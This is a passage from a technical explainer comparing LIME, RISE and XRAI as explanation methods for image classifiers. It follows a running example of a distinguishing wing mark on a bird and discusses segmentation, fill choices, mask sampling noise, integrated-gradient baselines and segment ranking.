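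Several variants try to make LIME more stable. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that the coefficients are sometimes tiny and almost uniform, so no region stands out. It replaces random sampling with stratified sampling, which draws copies from separate groups. *S-LIME* (2021) uses hypothesis tests to make feature selection more repeatable. SLICE, cited in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), aims to explain image classifiers consistently.

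Users of standard LIME can at least run it several times with different seeds. A superpixel that appears in the top five every time is unlikely to be there by chance, but repeated runs won't correct an error they all share, such as ranking the breast above the mark.

### Experiments with the segmentation

Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of segmentation algorithm open, but later experiments show that it matters a lot. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in images of blood cells. They marked the infected spot by hand and compared it with LIME's top superpixel in 85 correctly classified images. They scored each match with the Jaccard coefficient, the overlap of two areas divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for a perfect match.

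Quickshift scored 0.52 with its default settings and 0.89 after tuning. SLIC, which clusters pixels into more compact superpixels, scored 0.96, and Compact-Watershed, which grows regions outwards from starting points, scored 0.98. The researchers tuned every method except default quickshift to maximise this same score, so the results show how well each can do when the spot's location is known. A score of 0.98 would also be remarkably high for two outlines of a small spot, so I trust the direction of the result more than the exact values. The spot is a fairly good stand-in for a high-contrast wing mark, but the test measures localisation and can't show whether the classifier used the spot.

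Document images are closer to fine-grained classification. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a ResNet-50's decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. They compared standard superpixels with plain grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability rises as the most important regions are added back to a blank image, and the deletion score measures how quickly it falls as they are removed. High insertion and low deletion scores are better.

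| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear model ($R^2$) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes with a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Text boxes did best on three of the four measures. The 4 by 4 grid gave the most repeatable results, but it has only 16 regions to rank and can't isolate anything small. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the results less repeatable than SLIC's, which fits the sampling argument that more regions need more copies.

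Many of these documents carry small identification codes that reveal their class. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which such codes affected 25% to 50% of predictions. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. LIME with SLIC superpixels ranked it in the top five in only five of those 15, and about 39th on average in the other ten. This comparison somewhat favours text boxes because it includes only documents where they ranked the code first.

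Telnoff and colleagues attribute the low ranks to SLIC merging the code with its background, which they say dilutes the code's importance. According to Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis, merging alone shouldn't do this, because a superpixel that contains the whole code should get the code's full effect. Splitting the code between superpixels, or sampling error across many superpixels, seems at least as likely a cause.

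There is no equivalent of text-recognition software for birds, but a person can outline the relevant part. *LIMEcraft*, a tool by Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), lets users draw a region and divides it into superpixels separately from the rest of the image. They developed it partly because automatic superpixels work badly on noisy images, partly covered objects and patterns such as zebra stripes. Users can also change the region's colour and see how the prediction responds, which would directly test the effect of a coloured wing mark. However, the user has to suspect the mark before outlining it.

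Learned segmentation may reduce this manual work. Telnoff and colleagues cite a LIME variant by Knab, Marton and Bartelt that uses segmentation foundation models, which are large networks trained to outline many kinds of objects. These models might outline the bird or its wing neatly but still leave the mark inside a larger segment.

Another option is to refine the regions during the search. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that LIME never revises its initial segmentation. Their method, ReX, repeatedly refines its regions to find a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the classification. Its explanations average 3% to 5% of the image, which is still at least six times the area of the wing mark.

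### What fills a hidden superpixel

A classifier needs a complete grid of numbers, so LIME has to fill each hidden superpixel with something. By default, the package uses the superpixel's mean colour. If the wing mark is a uniform white patch with its own superpixel, the mean colour is the same white. Hiding the mark then leaves the image unchanged, and its coefficient will be close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. Garreau and Mardaoui note that this can happen to any important superpixel that resembles its replacement. The segmentation that isolates the mark best can therefore leave it out of the explanation, unless the user chooses a different fill.

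Filling a superpixel with grey removes a white mark but can introduce a new feature. On a wing, a grey patch might look like the plumage of a grey-winged species, so the probability of A could fall because of the patch LIME added. Grey also leaves the outline of whatever it covers. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the entire bird in 1,000 photographs and found that a classifier still identified 13.3% of them correctly with a grey fill and 26.4% with a blurred one.

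Heavily greyed images can also resemble unrelated objects. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 LIME copies of 200 images and found that about 20.5% were labelled jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). A classifier trained only on birds has no such labels, so it has to spread the probability over bird species, and the result may have little to do with the differences between them.

The alternative, LIME-G, fills the gaps with an inpainter, a generative network that produces plausible content from the surrounding image. The rest of LIME stays the same. The labels of LIME-G's altered copies were spread almost evenly. On ImageNet, the localisation error fell from 28.05% to 26.55% and the deletion score from 0.136 to 0.117, both modest improvements. Maps from different random batches of 500 copies also agreed more closely on average, especially with 150 superpixels instead of 50.

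For the wing mark, an ideal inpainter would continue the plain plumage across the gap, turning the bird into species B, which is the comparison a user would want. A real one might restore the mark or add a feature of a third species. The risk grows when half the bird is missing. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave their inpainter only the bird and had it fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there. LIME-G was more consistent overall, but the images on which ordinary LIME gave more consistent maps were mostly of birds and medium-sized objects.

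## RISE: averaging over random masks

LIME's explanations depend on where the superpixel borders fall. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that superpixels may not capture the regions a classifier responds to, so RISE instead covers the photograph with thousands of coarse random masks, one at a time. It treats a pixel as important if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

Each run of the classifier returns a probability for every class, so one batch of masked images gives a map for each class. In an example from the RISE paper, a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of two birds a 39% probability of containing a person, and most of the evidence in the map for "person" was on the bird on the left.

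### From an average to a map

Let $M$ be a random mask that is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, and let $f(I \odot M)$ be the class probability after multiplying the image $I$ by the mask, pixel by pixel. RISE defines the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected probability given that the pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

This expectation is a sum over all possible masks $m$, each weighted by its probability given that $\lambda$ is visible. That conditional probability is zero for masks that hide $\lambda$. For the others, it is $P[M=m]$ divided by the probability $p$ that $\lambda$ is visible. Multiplying by $m(\lambda)$, which is 0 or 1, covers both cases:

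$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m]$$

Even a 7 by 7 grid of cells has $2^{49}$ possible masks, or about 560 trillion, so RISE draws a random sample of $N$ masks and averages over those:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

RISE multiplies each mask by the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class for the masked image, then adds up the results. The sum has the same dimensions as the image, so it doesn't need resizing.

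### How RISE makes the masks

For a 224 by 224 image, the original procedure is:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the photograph by the result and run the classifier.

The interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masked photograph. It also leaves many pixels partly dimmed, neither fully visible nor fully hidden, so the conditional expectation describes the map only approximately. Hidden areas fade towards zero, which has much the same problems as LIME's grey fill.

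Petsiuk and colleagues settled by trial on 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. That is four to eight times as many model runs as LIME's default, but the runs are independent, so they are easy to do in parallel, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

### How coarse the map is

A mask cell is nominally 32 by 32 pixels, the same area as a cell in ResNet-50's last feature maps. Seven cells stretched over 256 pixels are each closer to 37 pixels wide, so the blur is slightly worse than the figures below suggest. RISE nearly always hides the small wing mark together with the feathers around it. If the probability of A then falls, we can't tell from that run whether the mark or the feathers caused it.

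The random shifts help a little by moving the cell borders, so feathers 24 pixels from the mark share a cell with it in some masks but not in others. Averaged over thousands of masks, the map's values decrease gradually away from the mark instead of forming a square block.

However, the slope is gentle. With 32-pixel cells, the correlation between the visibility of two pixels is about 0.72 when they are 16 pixels apart horizontally, 0.25 at 32 pixels, and zero at 64. If a classifier relied on a single point, its RISE map would therefore be a bump about 46 pixels wide at half its height. These figures were calculated from the mask procedure and don't appear in the RISE paper. A single bright Grad-CAM cell, enlarged in the usual way, is 32 pixels wide at half height, so RISE's default map is blurrier. Its peak can still fall on the mark, even though most of the highlighted area is plain plumage.

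A finer mask grid narrows the bump but breaks up the bird. Suppose the classifier recognises a bird only if it can see the whole head, which covers 64 by 64 pixels and lines up with the grid:

| Mask grid | Cell width | Width of the bump at half height | Share of masks that show the whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 32 pixels | 46 pixels | 1 in 16 |
| 14 by 14 | 16 pixels | 23 pixels | 1 in 65,536 |

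With the finer grid, 8,000 masks would probably never show the whole head. The probability of A would stay near zero whether or not the mark was visible, so the map would not highlight the mark, even though it would be sharp enough to isolate it. The effect is weaker in real classifiers because they can often recognise a head from parts of it, but smaller cells still leave fewer large shapes intact.

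Coarse grids remain common. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, with RISE as a neutral control for methods that use a network's internals. If such a method outperforms RISE, the study attributes the difference to the method's fit with the network's structure. On small defects, though, a method could also outperform RISE because RISE's grid cells are too large.

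### How small an effect RISE can detect

An irrelevant pixel doesn't get a value of zero. If its visibility makes no difference, the average over the masks that show it equals the average over all masks. In the following invented case, the overall average probability of A is 0.30:

| Place | Average probability when visible (RISE value) | Average probability when hidden | Difference $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
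| Breast | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Wing mark | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Sky | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rippled water | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.04 |

Showing the wing mark raises the probability by 0.08, but its RISE value is only 0.04 above the sky's. The overall average is $p$ times the visible average plus $1-p$ times the hidden one, so a place stands out from an irrelevant one by

$$S(\lambda) - \mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M)] = (1-p)\,d$$

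Setting $p = 0.5$ halves the effect. Stretching the colour scale to run from the lowest value to the highest makes the mark easier to see, but magnifies random error just as much.

A rough calculation, again not from the RISE paper, shows how large that error is. Suppose the probability of A has a root mean square of 0.3 over the masks and is roughly independent of whether two given pixels are visible. The two pixels should then have equal values, but with 8,000 masks their difference has a standard error of

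$$0.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{8000}} \approx 0.005$$

A place stands out by two standard errors if $(1-p)\,d$ is above 0.01, which means $d$ above about 0.02. With 4,000 masks, the threshold is about 0.027. The partly dimmed pixels weaken the signal more than the noise, which raises the threshold for 8,000 masks to roughly 0.03. The wing mark's effect of 0.08 is well above that, but an effect of 0.01 would be lost in the noise. Two standard errors is also a lenient test, because about one in 44 irrelevant cells would pass it by chance, and the grid has 49 cells.

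Keeping more of the bird visible would make the masked photographs more natural, but with $p = 0.9$ the mark would stand out by only a tenth of $d$. Detecting the same effect would take about 2.8 times as many masks if the root mean square stayed at 0.3. The root mean square would probably rise because the classifier would recognise the bird more often, which would require even more masks.

A high average probability also adds noise. Suppose a classifier gives A a probability of 0.9 whatever the mask hides, so the correct map is flat. If one pixel is visible in 4,050 of the 8,000 masks and another in 3,950, RISE divides each pixel's summed probabilities by the expected 4,000, which gives values of 0.91 and 0.89. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes this division as a correction for how often each pixel is visible, but it corrects only for the expected frequency. Dividing by each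 pixel's actual count would remove the error in this example.

### The same experiment as LIME, summarised differently

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by how they remove information, which output they explain, and how they summarise the results. For images, RISE and LIME remove information in similar ways and explain the same output, so in this scheme they differ mainly in how they summarise the results. LIME fits a linear model, while RISE scores each region by the mean output when that region is included.

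Covert and colleagues connect both summaries to the Banzhaf value, which measures a player's influence in a voting game as the average result when the player takes part minus the average result when the player doesn't. With equal weights and no penalty, LIME's coefficients equal these values, the $d$ in the table above. RISE uses only the first average.

With the same regions, the same fill and unlimited samples, each RISE value would be the overall average plus $(1-p)\,d$, so RISE would rank the regions in the same order as this simplified LIME. However, RISE values would not show the sign of $d$ directly. The water's LIME coefficient of −0.04 shows that it counts against A, but its RISE value of 0.28 shows this only when compared with the average of 0.30.

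Covert and colleagues compared explanations of 256 income predictions from census data and found that RISE's summary differed most from the others they tested, measured by Euclidean distance. This is limited evidence that the methods rank features differently, because adding the same constant to every value can produce a large distance without changing the order.

Like LIME, RISE can rank the breast, which the species share, above the wing mark, because it hides about half of the image. LIME at least gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, which RISE does not do.

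Ramis, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Facial Expression Recognition for People with Intellectual Disabilities*, compared LIME and RISE on networks that classified faces as happy, sad or angry. They aligned the faces and averaged the maps for each expression. LIME, with about 30 superpixels per face, gave more precise, less blurred maps than RISE, but the two mostly highlighted the same regions. The main exception was sad faces in the dataset of people with intellectual disabilities, where LIME highlighted the forehead and the area around the nose, and RISE highlighted the eyes. Ramis and colleagues take the general agreement as a sign of high reliability. It is good evidence against chance errors, especially after averaging, but weaker evidence against errors from hiding large parts of a face, because both methods do this.

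### Noisy maps and a brain-scan test

Petsiuk and colleagues report failures in which RISE found the important features in a photograph but also highlighted patches of background, which they attribute partly to using a limited sample of masks. They say noise is a particular problem when objects vary in size. This makes sense for a method with one cell size, since a cell that hides a single feature of a large bird might cover the whole of a distant one.

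They also report that average scores over whole datasets barely changed across three runs with different masks. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of images, so a single map can be much less stable than these averages. *GeoXplain* (2026) compared individual maps made with independent sets of masks for weather-forecasting models, and found that their average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. Both figures fit a simple model in which each map is a fixed pattern plus noise whose variance halves when the number of masks doubles. The model predicts a correlation of about 0.94 with 8,000 masks. But the test covered only nine cases, and bird classifiers may behave differently.

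RISE did badly in *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), which compared five methods on brain scans. The researchers used 1,252 images in which a ResNet-50-based classifier had correctly detected a tumour. From each RISE map, they added pixels, brightest first, until those pixels alone were enough for the classifier to report a tumour. They then compared this region with a radiologist's outline, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. RISE had the lowest average, 0.10, against 0.16 for LIME, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for ReX, which repeatedly refines its regions. RISE did better than LIME on a second measure that also accounts for size and distance.

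Chockler and a co-author also developed ReX, but the paper explains convincingly what went wrong with RISE. Its masks hid only about 10% of each scan, and the classifier still detected a tumour in 77% of the masked images. Because the classifier's answer changed so rarely, the maps were too bright almost everywhere. They also tended to highlight the front of the head, which the masks almost never covered. If the software divided by the expected visibility, as the original formula does, an area that was nearly always visible would score too high for that reason alone.

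Blake and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so every scan had the same masks and the error appeared in the same place each time. With bird photographs, if most of the birds are centred and a researcher reuses one set of masks, a chance bright spot could easily look like a consistent preference for the wing. Drawing new masks for each image would prevent this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the number, size and spacing of the masks, which would help readers judge how fine a detail a map could have shown.

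### Getting more from fewer masks

Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that a better choice of masks might reduce the number needed. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) instead changes how the model's outputs are analysed. Its method, HSIC-Attribution, blacks out random square patches and measures how strongly the output depends on whether each patch is visible, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of statistical dependence.

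The method compares the masked images in pairs. For patch $i$, a matrix $K_i$ has a high entry if two masks treat the patch alike, by both showing it or both hiding it, and a low entry otherwise. A second matrix, $L$, has high entries for pairs with similar outputs. If pairs that treat the patch alike also tend to have similar outputs, the patch gets a high score:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_i H L H)$$

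Here $n$ is the number of masks, $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and multiplying by $H$ on both sides of $L$ subtracts its row and column averages. An irrelevant patch therefore scores close to zero, whatever the average probability. But the score doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the probability, so rippled water that lowers the probability of species A could look as important as a mark that raises it.

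Novello and colleagues report that their method was as faithful as the best earlier methods that use only a classifier's outputs, and up to eight times faster. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also describes the method as more efficient than plain averaging over random masks. The patches still limit the resolution, and smaller patches break up the bird, as they do in RISE.

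HSIC-Attribution can also score pairs of patches. Subtracting the two patches' separate scores from the pair's score leaves the part due to their combination, provided that each patch is visible half the time and $K_i$ has a suitable form. Novello and colleagues give a puma's whiskers as an example of a detail that matters mainly in combination with other areas. If the wing mark straddled two patches and the classifier needed both halves, each patch might score low while the pair scored high. An ordinary heat map can't show this because it has only one value per location.

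## XRAI: ranking segments by integrated gradients

LIME and RISE hide whole regions of a photograph, so their results depend on how much each region covers. XRAI first assigns a value to every pixel, then groups the pixels into segments. The pixel values come from integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

### From a black image to the photograph

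A plain gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign $x$ no importance, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Image classifiers have a similar problem when they are confident, because a slight change to the photograph hardly affects the probability.

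Integrated gradients gets around this by measuring gradients at many points between a baseline, often a black image, and the photograph. The black image brightens in a straight line until it becomes the photograph. If $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the baseline and $t$ the position along the path from 0 to 1, the attribution of input $i$ (one colour value of one pixel) is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

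Here $f$ is the class probability. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's distance of 2 from the baseline gives 1, which is how much the output rose.

The match is no accident. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at a rate equal to the sum of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times each gradient. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives a property called completeness:

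$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, and they advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference in outputs.

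They also proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance, so they don't make integrated gradients free of assumptions. Integrated gradients can also divide credit differently from the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could arrive. If a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley-Shubik gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

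### Dividing up the probability of species A

With a few more invented assumptions, we can use completeness to work out the attributions in the wing-mark example. Suppose all three classes score 0 on a black image, so each has a probability of one third. As the photograph brightens, the scores rise in proportion to its brightness, reaching 9 for A, 8 for B and 2 for the duck. As before, the breast patch adds 3 to the scores of both A and B, and the mark adds 1.5 to the score of A alone.

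| Part of the photograph | Attribution for the probability of A |
|---|---|
| Wing mark | 0.35 |
| Shared breast patch | 0.08 |
| Everything else | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.40 (from 0.33 to 0.73) |

The mark gets about four times as much attribution as the breast. The breast favors A only over the duck, and the duck's probability has fallen below 2% by halfway along the path. After that, only A and B remain plausible, and the breast raises both of their scores equally.

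The baseline affects this result. If the classifier gives a black image a higher duck score of 4, which falls to 2 along the path, the breast's attribution doubles to 0.16 and the mark's drops to 0.28. LIME ranked the breast first in an earlier example for a similar reason, because its half-hidden photographs looked like ducks to the classifier. Integrated gradients doesn't hide parts of the photograph, but it depends on how the classifier responds to very dark photographs.

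That dependence can be strong. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, along the path for one image. The output rises early and then flattens, so most of the attribution builds up while the image is still dark. A classifier may never have seen such dark images in training, and there is no reason to expect it to distinguish similar birds in them as it does at normal brightness.

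### Dark plumage and the choice of baseline

A more obvious problem is that the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for a black pixel and a black baseline, so the pixel gets no credit however much the classifier relies on it. If the mark on species A were a pure black bar, its attribution would be zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a killer whale whose black parts are not highlighted in the map, and shows that a baseline of any single colour gives no attribution to pixels of that colour.

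Kapishnikov and colleagues found the same fault in a photograph of a black beetle, where the map highlighted the bright background instead of the insect's dark centre. XRAI therefore computes integrated gradients twice, from a black baseline and from a white one. For a colour value $x_i$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the sizes of the two factors always add up to one:

$$|x_i - 0| + |x_i - 1| = 1$$

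A black pixel now gets its attribution from the white baseline. The factor there is −1, but if darkening the pixel raises the probability of A, the gradient is also negative, so the attribution is positive. With both baselines, the map of the beetle covered dark and bright pixels.

Kapishnikov and colleagues' conclusion that every pixel now has an equal chance of contributing is a little too strong, because the equation omits the signs. For a mid-grey pixel the two factors are 0.5 and −0.5, so if the average gradient is the same on both paths, the two attributions cancel to zero. This always happens in a linear classifier, where using black and white together is equivalent to using a grey baseline. The gradients of a deep network usually differ between the paths, so the cancellation is rarely exact, but XRAI could still undervalue a grey wing bar.

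Other baselines also have problems. A blurred copy of the photograph assigns less attribution to pixels that resemble their neighbours, so it would tend to highlight the edges of a plain wing patch and neglect its interior. Random noise can match a pixel's colour by chance, but users can correct for this by averaging over many noise images. Real training photographs also avoid blindness to one colour, but they need more samples for the attributions to add up correctly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several of these options on 1,000 images and did not name a best one. Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred black and white baselines to random ones, partly because the map is then the same on every run.

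### Two pixels and their sum

Even with a good baseline, a single pixel's attribution can be misleading. Kapishnikov and colleagues demonstrated this with imaginary two-pixel images. They built many random functions that output 1 when both pixels have a brightness of 127 and less than 0.5 at every other point on a 20 by 20 grid, with smooth interpolation between grid points. Near the peak, both pixels are essential, because changing either one makes the output drop sharply.

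Integrated gradients nevertheless gave one of the pixels an attribution of zero in some runs. The functions differed only away from the peak, but the path from the baseline passes through the region where they differ. Likewise, two bird classifiers that respond identically to a photograph and its close variants could produce different pixel maps if they respond differently to very dark versions of it.

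The main argument for XRAI's regions is that the sum of the two attributions was reliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues say this sum is always 1. Strictly, by completeness, it is 1 minus the output at the baseline, which could be as much as 0.5 in their set-up, so the sum is still well above zero.

However, the two-pixel example does not show that totals for smaller regions are reliable, because its two pixels make up the whole image and completeness guarantees only the whole image's total. Some of the credit for a wing mark could still go to the breast or the sky. For smaller regions, the evidence is that Kapishnikov and colleagues observed more reliable attributions over areas covering entire objects. In their example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, individual pixels on both animals had positive and negative values for the class "cat", but the total was positive in the box around the cat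 and negative in the box around the dog. Two animals in separate boxes are easier to tell apart this way than a mark and the wing around it.

### The algorithm

XRAI combines the pixel attributions with a set of overlapping segments:

1. Segment the photograph six times, at scale settings of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200. Higher settings generally produce larger segments.
2. Discard segments smaller than 20 pixels and dilate the rest, which means expanding their outlines, by 5 pixels.
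3. Compute integrated gradients from the black and white baselines.
4. Start with an empty mask. For each segment, average the attributions of the pixels that are not yet in the mask.
5. Add the segment with the highest average to the mask, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the mask covers the photograph or no segments remain.

If $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, $s$ a segment and $M$ the mask so far, the average in step 4 is

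$$g_s = \frac{1}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

where $s \setminus M$ means the part of the segment outside the mask. The order in which segments join the mask is their ranking, and users often display only the top few percent of the image. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% covered one bird and the top 10% covered both.

The segmentation method, by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, groups pixels of similar colour. Visualime's *image segmentation*, a guide to segmentation for LIME, warns that segments differ enormously in size, their number varies a lot between images, and a badly chosen scale can make the result unintelligible. XRAI reduces this risk by using six scales, whereas LIME depends on a single segmentation. A wing mark that merges with the wing at a scale of 500 may still have its own segment at 50. XRAI's 20-pixel minimum segment size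 is also fairly low, since Felzenszwalb's examples in *Graph Based Image Segmentation* use minimums of 50 and 100 pixels. A mark of 4 by 4 pixels would still be too small, and its attribution would count only as part of a larger segment.

The paper is inconsistent about step 4. Its printed algorithm averages over the new pixels alone, as above, but according to a footnote, the reported results use the union of the segment and the existing mask. The footnote also says that using only the new pixels can produce better results.

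The choice between subtraction and union can change the ranking. Suppose the mask already holds 1,000 pixels with an average attribution of 10, and the candidates are a breast segment of 1,000 new pixels that average 8 and a sky segment of 100 new pixels that average 0. Subtraction ranks the breast first because its average is higher. Union ranks the sky first because adding the breast would lower the mask's average to 9.0, while adding the sky would lower it only to 9.1. The union rule favours small segments because they dilute the mask's average less, which may be why subtraction sometimes works better. The footnote refers readers to the released code, PAIR's *Saliency Library*, for more detail. The code and paper may not match, so a study that uses XRAI should report the software version and the gain function.

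### How dilation dilutes a small mark

XRAI dilates its segments to include both sides of a thin edge, because the attributions on the two sides are often related. The extra border matters mainly for small segments.

If dilation adds 5 pixels on each side, the 16 by 16 pixel wing mark becomes a 26 by 26 segment. Its area grows from 256 to 676 pixels, and 62% of those are ordinary plumage. A breast segment of 60 by 60 pixels grows to 70 by 70, which increases its area by only about a third. If the added borders have no attribution, the mark's average attribution falls to 38% of its original value and the breast's to 73%. The mark then ranks ahead of the breast only if its original pixels average about 1.9 times as much attribution as the breast's.

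| Size of the mark | Size after dilation | Share of the segment that is mark | Advantage per pixel needed to outrank the breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 18 by 18 | 20% | 3.7 times |
| 16 by 16 | 26 by 26 | 38% | 1.9 times |
| 32 by 32 | 42 by 42 | 58% | 1.3 times |

A larger photograph reduces the advantage the wing mark needs. At 448 by 448 pixels, the mark measures 32 by 32 and the breast 120 by 120, so with the same 5-pixel border the required advantage is only about 1.5.

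A mark the classifier really uses can meet any of these thresholds fairly easily. In the earlier calculation, the mark had an attribution of 0.35 over 256 pixels and the breast had 0.08 over 3,600, so the mark has about 60 times as much per pixel and would rank first. Even a mark with a total attribution of only 0.012 would rank above the breast. Ranking by average instead of total therefore suits small discriminative features, provided that they have their own segment. It also favours small segments that are high by chance, because an average over a few hundred pixels is noisier than one over several thousand.

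The assumption about empty borders probably makes dilation look worse than it is. In an eye-disease classifier, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the edges of retinal lesions had positive attributions while their interiors had negative ones. If a wing mark behaved like this, dilation would add useful evidence from just outside the edge. But the positive edge and negative interior would partly cancel in the average, and the map would not show that the network responded to the mark's outline.

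### The Sussex spaniel

Kapishnikov and colleagues include one fine-grained example, a photograph of a Sussex spaniel. As they showed more of the image, the Grad-CAM region grew outwards from one of the dog's eyes, while XRAI highlighted both eyes and the snout separately. They suggest that the ears, eyes and snout were the most important regions for identifying the breed.

As the threshold drops on a smooth Grad-CAM map, the region above it usually spreads out from a peak, while XRAI can add a segment anywhere in the image next. This would be useful when two bird species differ in both an eye ring and a wing bar.

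The photograph is only an illustration, because the researchers chose it and didn't report hiding the eyes or snout to see whether the classifier still recognised the breed. All spaniels have eyes and a snout, so the map also doesn't show what distinguished this one from a cocker spaniel.

### What users have found

In *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*, Schoop, Chen and colleagues (2022) used XRAI to explain a network that predicted whether people would think they could tap a given button or icon in a phone app screenshot. They replaced the automatic segments with the boxes that apps define around their interface elements, which reduced noise from the segmentation. For birds, hand-drawn outlines could replace the automatic segments, as they do in LIMEcraft.

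Schoop and colleagues warn that the known boxes can merge too much pixel detail when they are large, and that regions may leave out details a pixel map would show. They tested the system with professional designers and analysed responses from 13. Four found the heat map confusing or wanted better instructions, while two called it useful.

Schoop and colleagues also caution against comparing XRAI values between images. By completeness, pixel attributions add up to a change in probability, but XRAI averages them over segments of different sizes. Suppose the wing mark has a total attribution of 0.35 in each of two photographs. In one, it has its own segment, which covers 676 pixels after dilation. In the other, it shares a segment with plain feathers, and that segment covers 2,500 pixels after dilation. The mark's segment would get a value 3.7 times as high in the first photograph, although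 the classifier relied on the mark equally in both. Averaging XRAI maps over all the photographs of a species could therefore reflect the segmentation more than the classifier.

### Cost and later variants

XRAI uses the classifier almost entirely to compute integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps, which become 40 to 600 gradient passes with two baselines. An example notebook, *Computing saliency masks with the PAIRML saliency library*, uses 25 steps from a black baseline, so using both black and white baselines would take 50 passes. A gradient pass takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes, so 50 of them are equivalent to about 150 forward passes. That is far more than Grad-CAM needs but well below what LIME or RISE usually needs. At 300 steps per baseline, XRAI would need the equivalent of about 1,800 forward passes, more than LIME needs by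 default. The segmentation and ranking take extra time but don't run the classifier.

Using fewer integration steps saves computation but can introduce errors that matter on fine-grained data. In the wing-mark example, a 5% error in the total of 0.40 is 0.02, which is small compared with the mark's 0.35 but a quarter of the breast's 0.08.

XRAI can rank segments using any pixel-level attribution method, so improvements to integrated gradients could also improve its rankings. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) examines the sources of noise in path-based maps and replaces the straight-line path with one that adapts to the classifier. A less noisy pixel map should most improve the ranking of small segments.

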